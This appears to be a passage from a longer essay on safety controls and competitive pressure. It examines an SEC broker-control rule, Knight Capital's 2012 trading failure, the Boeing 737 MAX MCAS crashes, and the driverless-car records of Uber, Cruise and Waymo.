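The best check compared the United States with Canada, where the rule did not apply. The researchers matched 80 of the medium and small American shares with 80 Canadian ones of similar size, leaving out companies that traded in both countries. They had only daily data for Canada, so they used a rougher estimate of the spread. On that measure, spreads fell by 0.26 percentage points in the United States and by 0.09 in Canada. Calmer markets therefore probably explain some of the American improvement, but not most of it. The number of trades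 fell in the United States but hardly changed in Canada, so the Christmas holidays do not explain the drop.

The July stage of the rule is harder to interpret. Brokers then had to start rejecting implausible orders, which in principle ended naked access, yet price impact did not fall. Perhaps checking a single order's price and size is so quick that nobody lost their advantage, whereas keeping a running total of a client's exposure takes longer. If so, the benefit to investors came from the delay caused by the exposure check, and a faster version of the same check would have helped them less.

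Other research supports the idea that a small delay can help. *Liquid Speed* (2019), a paper on selling trading speed by the moment, cites a finding by two of the same researchers, Shkilko and Sokolov, that trading conditions improve when rain disrupts the microwave link between Chicago and New York. The paper also cites evidence that fewer shares were on offer when Nasdaq became faster. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average when IEX, which deliberately delays orders by 350 microseconds, became a full exchange. Qu, in *Market Liquidity after Banning Aggressive Proprietary Trading*, similarly found that spreads narrowed after a ban restrained fast traders in Stockholm.

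Slower trading is not always better. A study by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that fast traders also make offers that other people can accept, and a long enough delay would presumably drive those offers away. But each firm gained by being faster than the others, and investors lost very little if all the firms slowed down equally. A rule for all brokers suits that situation well, because a broker that added the checks alone would have lost its fastest clients.

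Measured by the number of trades, the rule reduced output by about 15%. Some of those trades took money from market makers and, through them, from investors, so the drop was not much of a loss overall, though it did hurt the firms whose strategies no longer worked. The study covered only four months, too short a period to show whether high-speed trading later recovered, and it did not measure the accidents that the rule was meant to prevent.

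### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, for its customers and itself. It had paid for a paper, *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, which warned about brokers with too few real-time controls and supported the SEC's proposal. Knight's failure happened more than a year after the first part of the rule took effect. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

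The fault was in a router, a program that takes a large order and sends it to the market as many smaller ones. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the large order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg, if used, would keep sending small orders even when the large order was complete.

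In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody else checked the work, because Knight had no procedure requiring it.

The programme started on 1 August. From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

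When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the reused signal started Power Peg, which sent small orders without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

Over about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost roughly $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other traders paid too much or too little. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped, because Knight was buying about as much as it was selling, so its trades were unlikely to push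 the whole market in one direction.

### The missing control

Knight's systems checked customers' orders before they reached the router, and the 212 orders were valid. The error arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which could have caught the error.

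A second control should have cut off the orders once Knight's total exposure became too large. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop an order. Staff could see the positions on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy.

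Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a working $100 million limit on them would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost roughly $7 million. The account's own $2 million limit, had it worked, would have stopped the router in less than a second.

Knight had reviewed its controls for the new rule and decided that they complied. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012 without noticing that, by mistake, it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The requirement was meant to make senior managers take responsibility for the controls, but it did not lead anyone at Knight to check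 the router.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

The railroads of 1893 neglected couplers partly because a brakeman's death cost them very little. Knight, by contrast, bore the $460 million loss itself, which was close to all of the measurable harm, and a second technician's time would have cost almost nothing by comparison. Knight seems to have overlooked the checks; the SEC's account does not suggest that it left them out to save microseconds. A firm can therefore have strong financial reasons and a legal duty to build a cheap control, and still not build it if nobody has thought about the particular way its system might fail.

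The case counts against the rule as a way of preventing accidents. The SEC relied on brokers to assess themselves and found Knight in violation only after the firm had lost the money. The settlement required Knight to pay an independent consultant to review its software and controls. Such a review might have found the gap earlier.

The Knight case is an even weaker argument for going without the controls. After the loss, Knight had serious trouble meeting its capital requirements, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings. Competitors that had built the checks properly had no reason to regret the expense.

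## The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition had more to do with the missing limits at Boeing than with the failure at Knight Capital, which seems simply to have overlooked the checks that would have saved it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

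Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry to match a new aircraft from Airbus, and had promised customers that their pilots would need little retraining. The main account of how these pressures affected the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote it, judge Boeing harshly but quote extensively from the company's emails and test records.

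### The A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees in January 2011 that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small airliner for the end of the decade.

That spring, according to the New York Times, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. American had bought only Boeings for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 Airbus A320-family jets. It also agreed to buy 200 Boeings, 100 of them a version of the 737 with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally launched.

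One industry analyst estimated that a completely new airliner would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose the cheaper option, the MAX, and had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers by March 2017, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it as safe to fly. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per aircraft. Boeing was right that its customers would go elsewhere if it was slow, and a safety control that delayed the MAX by several years could have lost it many orders.

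### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low, so the engines on the previous version were only 17 inches off the ground. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled and made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions.

A wing produces lift only while air flows smoothly over it. If the nose rises too far, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too large, the smooth flow breaks up and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall. Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle acceptably as it approached a stall. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted automatically, and most pilots did not know it existed.

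Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 two senior managers approved giving it more authority to move the stabiliser at low speeds, because the MAX had to meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. MCAS was therefore partly a product of safety regulation, but Boeing did not put adequate limits on the authority it gave the software.

Two omissions in the design of MCAS proved fatal. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single fault could trigger it. It could also activate repeatedly, and each activation could move the stabiliser further. Pilots who did not fully reverse the movement would find the aircraft increasingly hard to hold level.

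Boeing employees had noticed both problems. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor would make MCAS vulnerable. In June 2016 another employee asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. After a test flight that month, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot trying to counteract the system could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

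Boeing relied on pilots to correct any malfunction. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would react within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

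Boeing increased MCAS's authority in 2016 but did not analyse the possible failures again. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the increase without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had struggled. He said he had relied on the engineers' advice.

### Avoiding the simulator

An airline can switch to a new version of an aircraft more cheaply if its pilots don't have to train in a simulator. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots moving between versions, from reading a bulletin (Level A) to practising in a full simulator or a real aircraft (Level E). Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training, which pilots can do on a computer.

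Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing's staff understood that MCAS might put the training goal at risk. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising it as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. Boeing later told the committee that the same team had also decided to keep using the name MCAS. The committee accepts that Boeing told the FAA about the software and sometimes called it new, but the minutes show that the training goal influenced what Boeing emphasised.

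On 30 March 2016, hours after the managers approved the increase in MCAS's authority, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the increase, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

The training goal also helped keep a safety feature out of the aircraft. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, which Boeing had used on its larger 787. The feature computes an estimate of speed that can be compared with the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because the feature might have led to simulator training.

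None of these documents shows that Boeing relied on a single sensor in order to beat Airbus. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, so using it would have required no extra hardware. More likely, engineers trusted pilots to react quickly and did not revisit that assumption when they expanded the system. Pressure to save time and money made such a mistake harder to catch. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. Competition can be blamed more confidently for what pilots were not told than for the design.

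### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, MCAS began pushing down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta. A mechanic had just replaced one of its angle-of-attack sensors with a faulty refurbished one. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to switch off electric power to the stabiliser, and the plane landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the switches.

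The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA then analysed MCAS in detail for the first time. A draft report in February 2019 criticised some of the assumptions about pilots but concluded that Boeing had broken no rules. On 10 March a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

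Certification was a common mandate, since Airbus also needed the FAA's approval to sell to American airlines. It failed partly because the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The SEC had similarly left Knight to decide whether its own controls were adequate. A common mandate doesn't remove the pressure to cut corners if each competitor helps check its own compliance.

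### The new limits

Boeing's redesign added three authority controls to MCAS. The software now compares the two sensors' readings and does not activate if they disagree significantly. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

In each crash one sensor was giving false readings, so comparing the two sensors would probably have been enough to keep MCAS from activating. If both sensors had failed in the same way, the other two limits would still have restricted MCAS to a single push that the pilots could overcome. None of the three limits requires a pilot to diagnose the fault within four seconds.

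The limits on MCAS did not reduce the aircraft's passenger capacity, range or fuel efficiency, because MCAS was never meant to operate in ordinary flight. Like the fence around an early welding robot, they took away nothing the customer was paying for.

In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, a more expensive change that gave up one of the aircraft's main selling points.

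### What Boeing paid

In January 2020, ten months into the grounding, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The table compares that with what it might have paid for simulator training. The figures come from the House committee, with two exceptions. The third row is a hypothetical upper estimate, and the daily totals are reported losses per aircraft multiplied by the number of aircraft.

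| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| **If the FAA had required simulator training** | |
| Discounts owed to Southwest | $200 million to nearly $400 million |
| The same $1 million discount on all 3,600 orders | $3.6 billion |
| **After the crashes** | |
| Boeing's costs by January 2020 | Nearly $19 billion |
| Southwest's reported losses, 34 aircraft | $2.3 million a day |
| American's reported losses, 24 aircraft | $1.2 million a day |

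Even the $3.6 billion is less than a fifth of what Boeing lost. The $3.6 billion excludes orders that might have gone to Airbus. But at Moody's estimate of profit per plane, Boeing would have had to lose between 1,270 and 1,580 orders to be $19 billion worse off. That is 35% to 44% of the orders it had when the FAA certified the MAX.

This comparison has the benefit of hindsight, whereas a manager in 2013 would have weighed the certain cost of a control against a small chance of disaster. If safer software and better training had cost $400 million together, they would have had to cut the chance of a $19 billion loss by just over 2 percentage points to be worth buying. At $3.6 billion, they would have had to cut it by 19 points, and a manager thinking only of profit might reasonably have refused. But comparing readings from two existing sensors should have cost far less than either figure,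 and it might not have required simulator training.

Boeing had the money to spend more on safety. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's share price gave the company little sign that anything was wrong. The shares were worth $383 three weeks before that crash and $440 on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second. They had fallen to $355 by December 2019, before the pandemic.

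Boeing incurred nearly all of the $19 billion because it had lacked adequate controls, even though it incurred some of it while adding them. Investigators found further safety problems after the grounding, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020, twenty months after grounding it. In the spring of 2019, some people had expected a simple software fix to return it to service quickly. As with nuclear plants, changing a finished product cost much more than changing the design would have.

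Boeing's costs from the MAX grew after January 2020. It settled a Justice Department charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS, and customers cancelled hundreds of orders. Some would have cancelled anyway, because the pandemic had by then stopped most air travel.

### Market share and later problems

Boeing delivered slightly more airliners than Airbus in 2018, but Airbus delivered more in every year from 2019 to 2025. The grounding was clearly the main reason in 2019, since Boeing could not deliver its best-selling aircraft for most of the year. The pandemic complicates the comparison from 2020 onward, although it affected both companies.

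The later years provide less evidence about MCAS because the setbacks in that period had nothing to do with the software or the limits on it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. The FAA then limited production, and a strike later that year halted it for several weeks.

Boeing's manufacturing problems may have shared a cause with the crashes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality. He testified that when he said the military would stop production over such problems, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. Its poor position relative to Airbus since 2019 therefore partly reflects how it ran the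 company, not just one badly designed piece of software.

An American company lost ground to a European one after leaving controls out, which is the reverse of the country version of the competitive argument. However, Airbus could take only limited advantage, because an airline that cancelled a MAX might have to wait years for an A320neo. There were only two large manufacturers, each with thousands of unfilled orders, so customers could not leave Boeing as easily as they could leave a software company.

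### Computers that limit the pilot

Airbus had gone further than Boeing in automating flight. The A320 has had flight-envelope protection since it entered service in 1988. Computers between the pilot and the control surfaces keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers normally raise the nose only as far as the aircraft can go without stalling. The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, so its computers can usually reject one that disagrees with the other two.

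This limits the pilot's authority, whereas the MAX redesign limits the software's. Both can be sensible, since pilot errors and software errors can both be dangerous. But an automatic system that can override a pilot needs more reliable information than one that only gives a warning.

Envelope protection has not kept airlines from buying the A320. American ordered 260 of the family in 2011 after more than a decade of buying only from Boeing, and the A320 has since overtaken the 737 as the most-delivered jet airliner. Safety probably had little to do with these sales. The A320neo attracted airlines with its lower fuel bills, and the MAX sold in the thousands without comparable protection. The record suggests that airlines did not object to envelope protection, which counts against the competitive argument, but it does not suggest that they paid extra for it.

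### A slow race to the top

The MAX could be an exception in an industry that usually competes responsibly. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Hunt, a graduate researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for evidence of a race to the bottom in commercial aviation, in which companies sacrifice safety to innovate faster than their rivals. He interviewed experts from across the industry and found limited evidence of such a race and some evidence of a "(long, slow) race to the top".

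His study came out in August 2020, while the MAX was still grounded. Its finding is compatible with the MAX case, because standards can rise over decades even if one company lowers them on a particular project. But the study relies on interviews, which are better evidence of how people in an industry think than of what would have happened without regulators. People who have spent their careers in aviation may also think well of its safety culture. The finding applies to an industry in which manufacturers take years to develop an aircraft and need official approval to sell it, so it may not hold where companies release new software every few months.

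Airlines have also agreed not to compete on safety. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, an aviation professor at the University of North Dakota, observes that airlines don't advertise themselves as safer than one another. Higgins also describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labour and government organisations formed in 1997. Its members share safety data, and Higgins would like AI companies to do the same.

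Investigators once used flight recorders mainly to explain crashes. Analysts now also study recordings from ordinary flights to find problems before they cause an accident, such as aircraft approaching a particular runway too fast. Anyone working in aviation can also report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Pooling this information across airlines helps because a rare fault may appear only once at each airline, and nobody would recognise the pattern from a single case.

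Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. He does not separate the effect of shared reporting from the effects of better aircraft, training and regulation. The figure also excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

The MAX also exposed a gap in what companies share. Pilots can report what happens on a flight, but Boeing's clearest early warning came from its own simulator in 2012, six years before the first crash.

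## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all set out to run driverless taxis in American cities, but only Waymo still does. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, fourteen months after a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded city by city. Taxi passengers can switch companies on a phone, whereas an airline that wants to switch from Boeing to Airbus might have to wait years for a plane, so a careful firm should be more exposed to competition in the taxi market.

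### Uber and the brakes it switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account.

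The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

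The car did not brake for the next second. Uber had programmed a one-second pause because it was concerned about false alarms, in which a car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. The pause gave the software time to check or the operator time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

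The concern about false alarms was reasonable, because needless braking would have caused more rear-end collisions. Over the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had run into the back of the test car.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, which Uber's system switched off. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact, only a fifth of a second before Uber's software registered the emergency. They would have prevented the collision in 17 of the simulations, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real chances of avoiding the collision were probably somewhat worse.

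Uber and Volvo said the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to set which command the brakes would follow if the two conflicted. Yet Uber made Volvo's system available after the crash, so its engineers were evidently able to solve the problem. The basic hardware was already on the vehicle, as the second sensor was on the 737 MAX.

The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing cause. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people. Uber then gave operators a tablet that simplified their record-keeping and cut the crew to one. It said this change allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. Uber gave up a safety control to increase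 output, as the competitive argument predicts a firm under pressure will do.

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division. It rarely reviewed the videos of its operators at work, but in its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

Uber did have one strict authority control, which allowed the software to be engaged only on routes the company had already mapped. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber also capped the speed at 45 mph and kept the cars off highways. Waymo's practice of starting with a limited area therefore does not, on its own, explain why the companies' records differ.

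Investors continued to back Uber's self-driving unit at first after the death. According to Hu, Bellon and Lee (2020) of Reuters, a group that included Toyota and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the unit the following year, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber sold it to Aurora, a start-up, in a deal that valued it at $4 billion, 45% below the earlier valuation. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora, which became a larger competitor to Waymo. The crash probably explains only part of the lower price, because Uber also wanted to become profitable and the pandemic had cut demand for rides.

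### Cruise and the missing explanation

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. An authority control could have kept the car still after the collision until a person had checked the scene, with some blocked traffic as the main drawback.

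Cruise's account to regulators did it more harm than the collision did. A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the collision, including some who briefed officials that day (Cruise, 2024). Those employees planned to show officials a 45-second video and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the first collision.

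Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose everything. The firm's clients were paying for the review, and the firm did not interview the regulators, so its conclusion needs some support from elsewhere. Some evidence does support it. Cruise sent the full video to the federal road safety regulator within hours, and its employees said they had discussed the dragging fully with the city's police and fire departments. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

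Nine senior figures left Cruise, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Carscoops, a motoring site. AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024) also reports a $500,000 fine. Cruise was resuming operations when GM withdrew its funding in December 2024, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM had hoped for $50 billion in revenue from Cruise by 2030.

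In its announcement, GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not mention the accident. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Shepardson and Eckert, in *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, put GM's investment since 2016 at more than $10 billion. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* instead reports $2.4 billion of investment, more than $10 billion of operating losses and less than $500 million of revenue. Either way, Cruise did not fail for lack of initial funding.

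Cruise was costing GM over $1 billion a year, or more than $80 million a month, so each month of lost progress was far more expensive than the fine. GM's complaint about competition also suggests that the lost time was hard to make up, which is consistent with the competitive argument. But that argument is about time lost by adding safeguards, and Cruise lost time because it lacked one and told regulators too little.

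A critic of permits could argue that the regulator overreacted, because a human driver had caused the first collision and a software fix and a fine might have been enough. Instead, the suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service throughout California. This is a fair criticism of the penalty's size, but it is less persuasive against the decision to suspend, because a regulator that relies on companies to report accidents has to be able to trust their reports.

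### Waymo's gradual expansion

Waymo usually opens a new city to a few passengers at a time. In September 2026 it expanded to 14 cities when it began admitting users in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It then added nearly 250 square miles to its coverage in five areas within a week, according to an October report (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

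California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard's (2026) analysis of the state's data, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier.

The same data give a rough idea of how much a temporary limit can reduce ridership. Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and did not return to them until the end of July, more than two months later. Passengers took about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, compared with 330,400 at the April peak. If the pause caused the entire difference, it reduced ridership by around 42,000 rides a week, or 13%. Some of the drop may have had other causes, such as summer holidays, and freeway access also came back gradually.

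By September, weekly rides were 8% above the April peak. Waymo halted part of its service, lost customers for a few months and then recovered, so the premise that a lost market position is hard to regain did not hold in this case. Cruise's suspension lasted much longer and stopped its whole driverless service in the state. Waymo may also have been lucky that few competitors were ready to take its passengers. In a crowded market, a company could lose more customers during a pause of the same length.

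Waymo also pays people to help cars that get stuck. Its remote staff did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so this expense seems to grow in proportion to the fleet, unlike the one-off cost of designing a better brake.

### How much safer the cars are

Waymo (2026) compared its cars' crashes over more than 220 million miles, through March 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five areas over the same period. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the number of crashes avoided in each category, and the counts below are derived from those numbers.

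| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges in the last column show roughly how far chance alone could have moved Waymo's numbers. The calculation assumes that crashes are independent (a Poisson distribution) and that the human rate is known exactly. It isn't, so the true uncertainty is larger. The range is widest for serious crashes because the estimate is based on only about three, which is also too few to draw useful conclusions about deaths alone.

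Waymo produced the comparison itself, so its methods matter. An earlier study covering 56.7 million miles went through peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo's summary, the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo worked on some of the research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which has reason to want accurate crash rates, and that Waymo reports crash data to federal authorities. Some safety advocates still consider the data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026).

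Waymo's results may not apply to freeways or country roads, because its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance and the benchmark on its safety site is for surface streets. The comparison is also per mile, and Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second.

Most people who drive themselves don't cover empty miles between passengers. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, passengers driving themselves would have covered only the other half and had about 24 serious crashes instead of 48. Waymo's three serious crashes would still be 88% fewer, but the reduction in crashes with any injury would shrink from 82% to 64%. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares, so the original percentages are fairer for passengers who would otherwise have taken a taxi.

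Even with these adjustments, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong. They had 155 injury crashes where human drivers would have had several hundred, and luck could not plausibly explain that difference. The California data also support this conclusion. Collisions of every kind, including minor contact, fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though the cars drove 18% farther.

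### Did caution make the difference?

Waymo was the most careful of the three companies, but its survival is only weak evidence that care was the reason. If one of the three was bound to survive and chance alone decided which, it would be the most careful one a third of the time. Waymo had other advantages too. It grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, whereas Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015 and GM began investing in Cruise in 2016. Alphabet could also wait longer for a profit than Uber, which was trying to end its losses.

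After accidents, investigators went through Uber's and Cruise's internal records, but most of what is known about Waymo comes from Waymo. An equally thorough search of its files might turn up embarrassing decisions. The contrast between the companies may therefore partly reflect which ones investigators examined.

The cases are more informative about particular decisions. Uber could have kept a second operator in each car, though it would have had to run fewer cars, and it restored that safeguard after the crash. Uber was unlikely to lose customers by keeping the second operator in March 2018, because it had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars the previous November. But it stood to lose time. It had 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars, so staff were a substantial expense, and a rival that tested with one person per car could collect the same data with about half the crew.

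Cruise had even less to gain by not telling officials about the dragging. Disclosing it would not have required engineering work or reduced sales, though it might have led to bad publicity and a recall. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. As with Knight Capital's failure, the cause looks more like bad management than a deliberate choice to move faster.

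### The deaths that delay could cause

If driverless cars prevent injuries, keeping them off the road causes some. Critics of slow drug approval make the same argument about medicines. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer apply it to cars in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. They begin with two bills that failed in Congress after 2017, each of which would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of driverless cars and overridden some state rules. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, and Frazier and Thierer believe earlier deployment would have saved many of them. They call the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can identify the people a safer car would have saved.

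They are right that people also die under the status quo, and they acknowledge that the bills would not have prevented all the deaths. The number the bills might have prevented depends on how many driverless cars there would have been and how safe those cars were. About 40,000 people died in crashes each year. If driverless cars had done 1% of the driving and caused 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would have saved roughly 320 lives a year. If they had done the same share of the driving but been twice as deadly as human drivers, they would have caused about 400 more deaths a year.

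Frazier and Thierer say there was already clear evidence in 2017 that driverless cars were safer. Waymo's figures for 2026 cannot show that this was true in 2017, and in 2018 Uber's software could not recognise a pedestrian crossing the road. Waymo's cars may have been much better than Uber's, but a law that opened the roads to every company would have allowed both.

Early deployment could still be worthwhile if it made the cars improve faster. In the invented example, a dangerous first year that caused 400 extra deaths would still save lives overall if it brought the safer cars forward by two years, which would save 640. But the public would have to tolerate the first year. Uber had shut down its Tempe operation by May 2018, two months after a single death, so reckless testing can also delay the technology.

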